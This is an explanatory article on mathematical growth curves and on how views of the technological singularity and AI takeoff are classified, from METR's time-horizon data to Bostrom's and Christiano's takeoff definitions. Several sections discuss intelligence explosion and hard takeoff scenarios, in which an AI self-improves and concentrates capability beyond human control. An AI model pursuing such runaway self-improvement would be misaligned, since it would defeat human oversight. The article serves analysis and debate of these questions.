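# Takeoff, exponential growth or saturation: how views on accelerating technological progress are classified

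## Growth curves and the idea of a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, usually driven by artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that people can no longer follow or predict its effects on their lives. People who argue over whether one will occur mostly agree that progress has been rapid, but they disagree about the shape of the curve. Some expect the growth rate itself to keep rising, perhaps very abruptly. Others expect growth to continue at a constant percentage rate with no limit in sight, and still others expect it to slow down and level off. Each group can interpret the same record of past progress as the early part of the curve it expects.

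METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, most of them timed on human professionals, and found that the time horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to around 110 minutes for the same company's o3. METR kept adding measurements until May 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

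Kwa and colleagues called this growth exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Their curve is steepest at 6 June 2025 and flattens after that. Kwa and colleagues give a third reading in an appendix. They argue that a system able to do every task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so a trend that ended in such a system would have to be faster than exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that the data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

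### Three equations

Let A be a quantity such as a population, an economy's output or a time horizon. Then dA/dt is the amount A gains per unit of time, and dividing this by A gives the growth rate. A town of 1,000 people that gains 20 a year and a city of a million that gains 20,000 both grow at 2% a year. The doubling time is how long A takes to double. The three curves differ in what happens to the growth rate as A increases.

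Under exponential growth, nothing happens to it:

dA/dt = kA

Here the constant k is the growth rate. The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is also constant, at about 0.693/k. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of an animal population whose growth is proportional to its size, where k is the birth rate minus the death rate. Growth never stops under this equation, but A is finite at any given date.

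Economists often allow for other cases by raising A to a power:

dA/dt = kA^r

The power r is the growth exponent. With r = 0, A gains the same amount every year and its graph is a straight line. Values between 0 and 1 give something faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, and r = 1 is the exponential again. With r above 1 the growth rate is kA^(r−1), which rises as A rises. Growth feeds on itself more than proportionally, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the curve is a hyperbola. For r = 2 the solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − A₀kt). The bottom of that fraction reaches zero at the time 1/(A₀k), and before then A passes every finite level. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. On a graph it is a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve climbs towards without ever crossing. (Some kinds of growth overtake every exponential and still have no asymptote, though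 this particular equation cannot produce them.)

Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time if the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ord describes a toy model from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems improve the computers they run on. Each doubling of computer speed makes these AI researchers twice as fast, which halves the time until the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series is over after four years.

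Logistic growth goes the other way:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

M is the ceiling. While A is small compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one. As A approaches M, the bracket shrinks toward zero and so does growth. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) call the bracket a damping term in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, and list the usual applications: the spread of a technology, the cumulative cases of an epidemic, and a population nearing what its environment can carry. The growth rate falls from the beginning, but the absolute gain per year rises until A reaches half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then falls.

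The solution of the logistic equation is A(t) = MA₀e^(kt)/(M − A₀ + A₀e^(kt)), where M is the ceiling on growth. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) notes that this formula becomes the exponential as M becomes arbitrarily large. So someone who expects exponential growth for the next thirty years and someone who expects saturation may disagree only about the size of M.

Whether growth appears to level off also depends on the measure. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so improvement on a fixed test must eventually level off, even if the underlying ability keeps growing. The time horizon has no such maximum, so Ge and colleagues accept it as a suitable measure for testing whether growth is exponential, though they dispute METR's conclusion.

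### Logarithmic plots

On an ordinary graph, all three curves start out nearly flat and then bend upwards, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. A logarithmic plot spaces its vertical axis by ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The steepness of a curve on such a plot is proportional to its growth rate, so an exponential becomes a straight line. A hyperbola bends upwards more and more sharply as it nears its asymptote. A logistic starts out almost straight and then levels off.

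The inflection point of a logistic curve, where an upward bend turns into a downward one, is not visible on a logarithmic plot. There the curve gets less steep from the start, and at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling, it has about half its original slope.

METR's result is a straight line of this sort. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on each model's release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the time horizon grows about 3.4-fold each year.

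### A worked comparison

Suppose all three curves start at 1 and have k = 0.3466 a year, so that each begins with a growth rate of about 35% a year. The exponential then doubles every two years. It grows by 41% over the first full year because the growth compounds continuously. The logistic has a ceiling of 100 and the hyperbola a growth exponent of 2.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Hyperbola, r = 2 |
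|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 3.26 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 | diverged after 2.9 years |
| 10 | 32 | 24 | – |
| 20 | 1,024 | 91 | – |

The hyperbola is soon easy to distinguish from an exponential because its exponent of 2 is steep. It reaches 3.3 after two years and about 34 after 2.8, and it diverges a month later. A hyperbola with r = 1.1 and the same start reaches only 4.4 in year 4 and 70 in year 10, and it diverges after almost 29 years. Someone who had just the first four years of that curve, with ordinary measurement error, could easily mistake it for an exponential.

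The logistic is even harder to distinguish from an exponential. In year 4 it is 3% below the exponential, and few measures of technological progress are accurate to 3%. By year 10 the gap is about a quarter, but it can still be hard to detect because a forecaster has to estimate k from the same data. An exponential with a slightly longer doubling time, about 2.2 years, matches the logistic in years 0 and 10 and differs from it by at most about 9% in between. For year 20, however, that exponential gives nearly 600, while the logistic gives 91.

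The higher the ceiling, the longer a logistic curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential one. With M at 1,000, the logistic reaches 31 in year 10, compared with 32 for the exponential, and its inflection point comes just before year 20. Each further tenfold increase in the ceiling delays the inflection by about 6.6 years.

Sandberg and colleagues trace the problem to the damping term. Early data were collected while that term was still close to 1, so they contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point. Data from after the inflection constrain the ceiling much better than they do the initial growth rate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports the same problem in a statistical analysis, where inferring a logistic's ceiling from early and middle observations left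 an extremely wide confidence region.

More precise measurements would not necessarily help predict where growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves in which the damping term stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Up to that point every curve is a pure exponential, so even infinitely many error-free measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Three perfect measurements would completely determine a true logistic curve, but real measurements are imperfect, and nobody knows beforehand that the process is a true logistic.

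The early part of a logistic curve also looks like a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so a good straight-line fit is weak evidence that growth has no ceiling. A fitted S-curve is not much more reliable. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real inflection arrived. An S-curve that puts the turning point of AI progress around the present therefore deserves some suspicion. A stronger case for either continued exponential growth or saturation needs an argument about what drives the growth and what might exhaust it.

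### Where the word "singularity" comes from

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on early electronic computers. They discussed how technological progress kept speeding up, and how it seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gives no equation or date. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a kind of point near which a function behaves far more wildly than a hyperbola does near its asymptote, but one remembered sentence is not enough to show that either man meant the term technically.

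The link to AI came separately. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought someone would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

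*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined the two ideas. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, presented it at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He described the singularity as the point at which people have to give up their existing models because those no longer fit the world. He quoted both Ulam and Good, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

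That definition is about the limits of prediction and does not require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge used mathematical terms loosely, calling the event an "exponential runaway" although an exponential has no singularity. He also described what would happen if the singularity never came, a scenario that corresponds to logistic growth in the terms used here. Hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and people would look back on a golden age that was also the end of progress.

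Later writers have mostly used the word "singularity" without meaning that anything becomes infinite. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, includes infinite progress in finite time among the word's many meanings but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He complains that the name has led critics to assume a mathematical singularity and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Ord is also unsure whether anyone working on the question believes that a real quantity will go to infinity. Even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the people the public most associates with the singularity, found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

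According to Ord, people who use hyperbolic models believe that a hyperbola may describe some substantial stretch of the future better than an exponential would, and that something will interrupt the growth before the asymptote. Exponential models may likewise hold only for a time, since many real exponentials turn out to be the first part of an S-curve. A person can therefore consistently expect both a period of hyperbolic growth and an eventual ceiling. Such a person disagrees with those who expect saturation about how high the ceiling is and how growth behaves before reaching it.

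In 2026 several heads of AI companies began to say that the singularity was already happening. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun. In the speech, which he printed in *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark quotes Vinge and explains his claim as a forecast that AI will speed up progress across science in the coming years. Such a speed-up could be the start of a hyperbola or part of a logistic curve that has not yet reached half its ceiling, where each year's gain is still larger than the last.

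## How views on accelerating progress have been classified

Clark's forecast fits more than one curve, and the word "singularity" doesn't make clear which one he means, because by the late 1990s people were using it for very fast change, for machines smarter than people and for a future that nobody can foresee. Several writers have since tried to sort out these uses, often treating the shape of the curve as secondary. Some classify views by the reason for expecting a singularity, some by the kind of event it would be, and some by how much a person trusts long-range forecasts.

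### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided singularity discussions into three schools of thought. He gave each school a core claim and a stronger claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, is that technological change speeds up because it feeds on itself, while people tend to expect about as much change as they have already lived through. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The school's strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a milestone such as AI will arrive.

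Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky compares this to predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could do that would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level, and by the same reasoning only a superhuman mind could predict what a superhuman mind would do.

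The intelligence explosion school follows Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself a member. It holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, a first improvement would lead to only about nine more before the chain died out. Above one, the chain can continue until something else stops it, and Yudkowsky expects it to produce superintelligence (minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones) before it reaches physical limits.

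Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support each other. If advances in technology speed up further advances, tools for improving intelligence arrive sooner. Those tools produce smarter minds, which can build still better tools and make the future strange.

The strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event horizon claim implies that such predictions are impossible, and the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that they are too slow, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky does not spell it out, but these two claims also conflict with each other, because the intelligence explosion claim predicts that superhuman minds would keep improving themselves up to the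 physical limits, while the event horizon claim rules out predicting what they would do.

These conflicts concern only the time after smarter-than-human AI arrives. A person can, without contradiction, use a smooth exponential to estimate when it will arrive and decline to forecast anything after that, roughly as Vinge did in 1993.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called Yudkowsky's taxonomy useful and added a distinction between three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, it is a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers uses a moderate sense, in which machines design better machines, as Good described, whether or not speed or intelligence goes to infinity.

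He also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster computers speed up the work of designing faster computers. Either could happen without the other. If every machine can use two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast, infinitely many steps fit into four calendar years, as in Solomonoff's model. Without the speed-up, intelligence grows by 10% every two years, an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of about 14.5 years. The same loop of self-improvement can therefore produce either a vertical asymptote or growth of about 5% a year, so knowing that someone belongs to the intelligence explosion school is not enough to tell which curve they expect.

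On LessWrong, a discussion site where many people interested in AI risk write, "singularity" mostly means an intelligence explosion. According to AISafety.info, an introductory guide, the term is used inconsistently and is no longer common among people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg found more than three uses. His 2010 overview credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noting the same three main groups in 1998, but it lists nine meanings:

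- accelerating change: exponential or superexponential growth in technology, with economic and social change to match
- self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology
- intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop
- emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- prediction horizon: the future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge
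- phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans or AI succeeding humanity
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings larger payoffs but also instability, and ends in a crisis
- inflection point: growth follows a logistic curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts slowing down
- infinite progress: some field advances at a speed that becomes infinite by a definite date

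Only the last two specify a particular kind of curve. "Accelerating change" covers both exponential and superexponential growth, so it groups together people who disagree about whether the growth rate will rise. Self-improving technology is a cause that could produce either kind of growth. Superintelligence or a phase transition could in principle occur under almost any growth curve.

Sandberg adds two axes. A singularity may be local, with one entity or small group racing ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing. It may also be fast or slow, and he distinguishes the timescales of computers, hardware development, human lives and history. He notes that people also disagree about whether the important thing is a single moment, its uniqueness in history, the nature of the process or the long trend behind it.

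He then labelled published growth models with the meanings they could represent. He gave Kurzweil's model two labels, accelerating change and self-improving technology, and gave Solomonoff's model those two and infinite progress. He labelled the logistic model only with the inflection point. He found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and suggested that this might be the most important and hardest problem in the field.

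### Three features of a singularity

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, instead look for what the accounts have in common. They describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reduces all careful accounts of such an event to three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The earlier definition included only the first two because superintelligence was taken to be implied.

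The acceleration may be in intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or the timing of evolutionary milestones. Superintelligence may be artificial or come from enhancing people. Eden thinks confusing these two routes has done much harm to the debate, since writers usually describe the artificial route as a threat and the human one as a triumph.

The discontinuity in Eden's definition is a turning point in history that can last anywhere from a few hours to several decades. He thinks the singularity metaphor comes more from black holes, where an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon, than from vertical asymptotes. His definition is therefore compatible with a smooth curve.

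Eden's test case is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures evolution by the rate at which systems process energy relative to their mass. Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects something like superintelligence to emerge, but sees no reason to think this step more important than the earlier emergence of other complex systems. His view therefore has two of the three features but lacks discontinuity, which two people could dispute even if they agreed on every number in a forecast.

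Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reads the 2012 definition as a template in which one chooses a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that this will lead to a discontinuity in history. "Accelerate" can mean that the gain per year increases or that the growth rate increases, and exponential growth accelerates only in the first sense. Thorstad points out that even sustained exponential growth may be too slow for what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and 20 years if the quantity doubles every two years.

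A logistic curve also accelerates until it reaches half its ceiling, by the weaker standard that the gain per year keeps increasing. Someone who expects saturation can therefore accept everything that Eden and his colleagues say about past acceleration and disagree only about whether it will last long enough to bring a discontinuity.

### Fisher and Severini's camps and worlds

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) classify people by their beliefs about history and prediction. They ask who believes advanced AI will transform society at all, regardless of whether its effects will be good or bad. "Transformationalists" think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, is approaching and will have a profound effect. "Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations.

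Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable. Fisher and Severini place Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in this group. Their earliest example of this style of thought is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Weak transformationalists consider the change likely. Bostrom, for example, makes it conditional on present trends in technology continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible.

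Weak skeptics are also willing to forecast the distant future, but they use different models or expect different growth rates. Fisher and Severini's main example is Theodore Modis, who fits S-curves to long historical trends. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. The philosopher Margaret Boden is one, and the economist Daron Acemoglu comes close, because he limited an analysis of AI's effects to ten years.

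"Strong" means nearly opposite things in the two camps, since a strong transformationalist is certain about the distant future and a strong skeptic thinks nobody can know it. The two weak groups use much more similar methods. Fisher and Severini hold S-curves to the same standard as exponentials. They note that Modis once fitted a curve that had internet use leveling off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans were online when Fisher and Severini wrote.

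They also doubt the evidence for weak transformationalism. Bostrom relied on surveys of AI experts. In the survey they criticise, only 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. These figures are a good reason to expect biased answers, but they are weaker support for the further suggestion that the forecasts were singularity thinking in disguise, because a low response rate doesn't show where the respondents got their beliefs.

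According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps, and science cannot prove the answers to any of them:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognise it?
2. How long a stretch of history is appropriate for predicting technology?
3. Will technological development be exponential, or will it be linear or eventually stagnate?

They argue that a transformationalist has to defend non-biological intelligence, a historical process that stays much the same over the long term, and continued exponential progress, while a skeptic needs to reject only one of these. Kurzweil does have to defend all three, since he traces a single trend back to the Big Bang. Someone who argues as Good did, from what a machine that designs machines could do, has less to defend because that argument needs no law of history. Chalmers also avoids much of the question about non-biological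 intelligence by measuring intelligence entirely by what a system does, leaving open whether it understands anything.

For the third question, Fisher and Severini distinguish three possible worlds by comparing the growth of bottlenecks, B, with the growth of innovations, I. A bottleneck is a lack of progress in one area that holds back the areas depending on it. In a stagnation world, B > I, and each innovation takes more time and effort than the last. In a steady-state world, B = I, and new ideas keep pace with new obstacles. In a singularity world, B < I, and each innovation makes later ones easier.

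They make four assumptions. The first is that bottlenecks and innovations both arise in proportion to the existing level of technology. The second is that bottlenecks do not change that level. The third is that innovations raise it, presumably in proportion to the technology already there. The fourth is that as technology advances, people need more of it both to recognise the next bottleneck and to create the innovation that overcomes it.

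Fisher and Severini give no growth equation, but their three worlds seem to correspond to falling, constant and rising growth rates. On that reading, growth is exponential in the steady-state world. Yet they place Kurzweil's exponential growth in the singularity world and describe the steady state as a mixture of slowing down and speeding up. Moore's law illustrates this conflict, because its growth was exponential while innovation kept pace with growing obstacles (B = I). Thorstad, citing the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but huge increases in labour and capital kept the doublings going.

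### The classifications compared

The table uses the strong form of each of Yudkowsky's schools. The last column gives the nearest match among takeoff, exponential growth and saturation. The three worlds come with no forecast of which will occur, so their entries for predictability and evidence describe the kind of argument they prompt.

| Position | Shape of curve | Cause | Predictability | Attitude to evidence | Nearest match |
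|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Smooth, typically exponential | Technology feeds on itself | High, including dates | Extrapolates past trends | Exponential growth |
| Event horizon | Unspecified | Smarter-than-human minds | None once they exist | Past trends lose their value | Takeoff, loosely |
| Intelligence explosion | Steep, perhaps uneven, up to physical limits | Intelligence improves intelligence | Direction, but not the exact path | Argues from a mechanism | Takeoff |
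| Inflection point | Logistic | Feedback, then limits | Slowdown expected, date uncertain | Fits S-curves | Saturation |
| Infinite progress | Singular | Strongly increasing returns | A definite date, within the model | Takes the equation literally | Takeoff at its most extreme |
| Three-feature singularity | Bends upwards, otherwise open | AI or human enhancement | Poor beyond the turning point | Combines trends and milestones | Takeoff |
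| Strong transformationalism | Exponential or faster | Technology's momentum and competition | Outcome certain | Treats history as lawlike | Exponential growth or takeoff |
| Weak transformationalism | Same, if trends continue | Same, if superintelligence is feasible | Probabilities | Expert surveys, conditional arguments | Exponential growth or takeoff |
| Weak skepticism | Often logistic | Competition and natural limits | Fair, with the right model | Long-run data, other models | Usually saturation |
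| Strong skepticism | None offered | Unsolved obstacles | Short or medium term only | Rejects long extrapolation | None |
| Stagnation world | Falling growth rate | Bottlenecks outgrow innovations | Depends on future obstacles | Research is getting harder | Saturation, or slow growth |
| Steady-state world | Roughly constant growth rate, or ups and downs | Innovations keep pace | Average easier than timing | Setbacks and recoveries | Exponential growth, loosely |
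| Singularity world | Rising growth rate | Innovations outgrow bottlenecks | Depends on the feedback lasting | Progress lowers later costs | Takeoff |

Believers in the event horizon decline to draw the later part of the curve because they expect change so drastic that present knowledge will be useless. Strong skeptics also decline to draw it, but because they see no good reason to expect such change.

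### Cases that cross the categories

Classifications differ on where to place Kurzweil. Yudkowsky classes him under smooth exponentials, while Fisher and Severini class him as a strong transformationalist who expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. His own mathematics doesn't exactly fit either description. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify a growth exponent above 1. He preferred to multiply the linear growth term by a logarithm, which in its simplest form gives dA/dt = kA log A. The proportional growth rate, k log A, rises without limit, but A stays finite at every date.

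He also accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve, levelling off as a new one takes over, so that overall growth continues. Fisher and Severini report that he replied to Modis that they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. The most famous singularitarian therefore expects superexponential growth without an asymptote, made up of technologies that each saturate.

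The economist Robin Hanson is hard to classify for another reason. He modelled the history of world output as a series of exponential eras, for hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate. Between eras the rate jumps about a hundredfold, in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Hanson suggests that another jump could come this century, and in his model of an economy with machine workers, output doubles in months. His view may therefore look exponential over a few decades, but it is a takeoff across a transition between eras.

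Hanson, however, has argued against the idea that a single team could improve its AI in private and then overtake the world economy. His explosion is global, while Yudkowsky's could be local. They can both expect a takeoff and still disagree about who would control the result. Sandberg's extra axis includes this difference, which a graph of total output would not show.

Some people expect linear progress, which is not one of the three curves. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of total investment. If investment grows exponentially, the number of first-rate findings therefore grows linearly. Second-rate findings may still grow in proportion to investment, so progress at the same laboratories could be linear or exponential, depending on whether one counts first-rate or second-rate findings.

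Even linear progress could end in what feels like a takeoff. Sandberg formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence gains the same amount every year. People barely notice the gains while machines are far below them. Then the machines pass through the fairly narrow human range and keep improving, which looks like a sudden leap even though progress has not accelerated. This is a problem for Eden's claim that every careful account includes acceleration, because superintelligence and a turning point in history can both occur without acceleration.

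Cycles are even harder to classify, because the upswing looks like the start of a takeoff and the top looks like saturation. Sandberg reviews a 2007 model of city growth by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, in which larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person. With a growth exponent above 1, the model heads for a singularity. Such increasing returns lead other people to expect a takeoff, but Bettencourt and colleagues expect resources to run short first. Growth then reverses and the city collapses unless an innovation loosens the constraint and starts a new cycle. Each cycle has to be shorter than the one before.

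Resource depletion can also cause a less dramatic collapse. In one outcome of a population model by Rein Taagepera, the population levels off as resources run out and then probably declines. Until the decline begins, the curve looks much like a logistic curve.

Stagnation also differs from saturation, because a growth rate can fall forever without the quantity reaching a ceiling. With a growth exponent of 0.5, for example, technology would eventually grow roughly with the square of time. It would still grow by more each year than the year before, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

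### Whether the inflection point is only a definition

Yudkowsky found another definition of the singularity in an old list of questions and answers by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. They defined it as an inflection point, "the time when technological development will be at its fastest". He refused to count this as a fourth school of thought because it was only a definition, and he thought a school needed premises and a conclusion. He asked what made the moment interesting and what followed from it.

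*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, to which Hibbert, Eder and colleagues contributed, gives premises for one version of the Extropian view. It starts from a feedback loop in which a technology such as agriculture allows a larger population, and more people then find the next technology sooner. It adds that growth should slow as it nears fundamental limits such as the speed of light. It concludes that progress must be fastest at some time in between, and calls this a singular event because it happens only once.

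The argument has a gap, because a falling growth rate does not guarantee an inflection point. Sandberg notes that a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach a volume proportional to the cube of the time elapsed. Its growth rate would fall towards zero, but the volume added each year would keep rising, so there would be no inflection point. An argument for saturation therefore needs a ceiling on the quantity itself as well as limits on speed.

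Sandberg suggests that knowledge could have an upper limit, without claiming that it does. If the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, and new ones become harder to find as people discover more, then knowledge could follow a logistic curve. The inflection point could be very far away, because the known physical limits on storing information are very high. A one-kilogram system a metre in size could hold up to about 10^43 bits. The rate of progress may also peak several times, as one technology after another speeds up and slows down, so the claim that the fastest moment happens only once requires a limit on the whole sequence of technologies.

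A logistic curve gives a better answer to Yudkowsky's question about consequences, because it leads to substantial claims that evidence can count against. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first. Anyone who places that point in the present is therefore claiming that all future progress, however long it lasts, will add only about as much as people have achieved already, and that annual gains should begin to shrink. D. J. LePoire, for example, fitted a logistic to the history of physics and placed its centre in 1925, which implies that physicists had made half of all the progress they will ever make before quantum mechanics was complete.

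## What is meant by takeoff

A takeoff is a move from the present pace of progress to a much faster one, usually attributed to AI, but the term does not specify what exactly has to be fast. Vinge sorted scenarios into "hard" and "soft" takeoffs in an email discussion in 1998 without giving a threshold for either, and later writers have defined takeoff speed by quite different things. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen definitions, because people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often turned out to mean something unexpected when asked to be specific.

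### Four claims in one word

Most of the confusion about takeoff comes from four claims that people tend to make together, though each can be true without the others: that the transition is short, that it is discontinuous, that it is concentrated in one project, and that the growth rate keeps rising.

A takeoff is short if little calendar time passes between its beginning and its end. A short takeoff can still be smooth. For example, the hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2 in the earlier worked comparison climbs from about 3 to 34 in less than ten months, with no break in the curve.

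A takeoff is discontinuous if an advance pushes some measure of progress well above what one would expect from past progress. Katja Grace, who studies historical cases of such jumps, measures their size in years of progress at the previous rate. Yudkowsky's example of an abrupt jump is AlphaGo, a program that broke the trend in Go performance with little new AI technology. It did not speed up the world economy. Grace's definition depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Extrapolating from the 1700s would have badly underestimated progress in the 1800s, even if no single year contained a jump.

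A takeoff is concentrated if one project or small group gets far ahead of everyone else, which Sandberg calls a local takeoff. A concentrated takeoff can still take a long time. The first humans displaced their closest relatives almost completely, but they took tens of thousands of years to spread over the world.

The last claim is that growth keeps speeding up, rather than jumping once to a new pace and staying there. This acceleration can be too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, world output took about 6,000 years to double after 10,000 BC and then doubled again in 1,000 years.

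### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and Bostrom's clock

"Hard takeoff" usually means a quick and sudden transition to superintelligence. Yudkowsky calls it "FOOM". His definition, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, specifies a transition that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and adds that capability is concentrated in an AI far smarter than anything else around. A soft takeoff is then any takeoff that isn't hard, so two people who both expect one may agree on very little, since one may expect a long transition and the other a quick one shared among many firms.

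According to AISafety.info, a hard takeoff does not require an AI that rewrites itself. The site also reports that Yudkowsky has come to think ordinary improvements by human engineers may produce leaps large enough for a hard takeoff before self-improvement gets going.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom dropped most of this vocabulary and classified takeoffs by duration alone. He measured from the point when a machine reaches roughly human-level intelligence to "strong superintelligence", which vastly exceeds the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A takeoff of three weeks fits none of these categories. Bostrom chose the timescales based on what people could do in response, since governments could react to a slow takeoff but nobody would have time to react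 to a fast one.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the equation behind his estimate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. Bostrom expected the effort to rise steeply after "crossover", the point beyond which most of it comes from the system itself, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. The equation is true by definition, so any forecast depends on the values given to the two quantities. According to the guide, crossover is probably not near. In its example, Google makes its search 10% faster. If employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

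Bostrom starts timing takeoff when AI reaches human level, so weaker systems could transform an economy for ten years beforehand and the takeoff that followed could still be fast in his sense.

### Christiano's economic test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was interested in those earlier years. His essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

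Even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any world economic growth in living memory. In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles in four years. At 3% a year, the figure he starts from, it would grow by about 13% in that time.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

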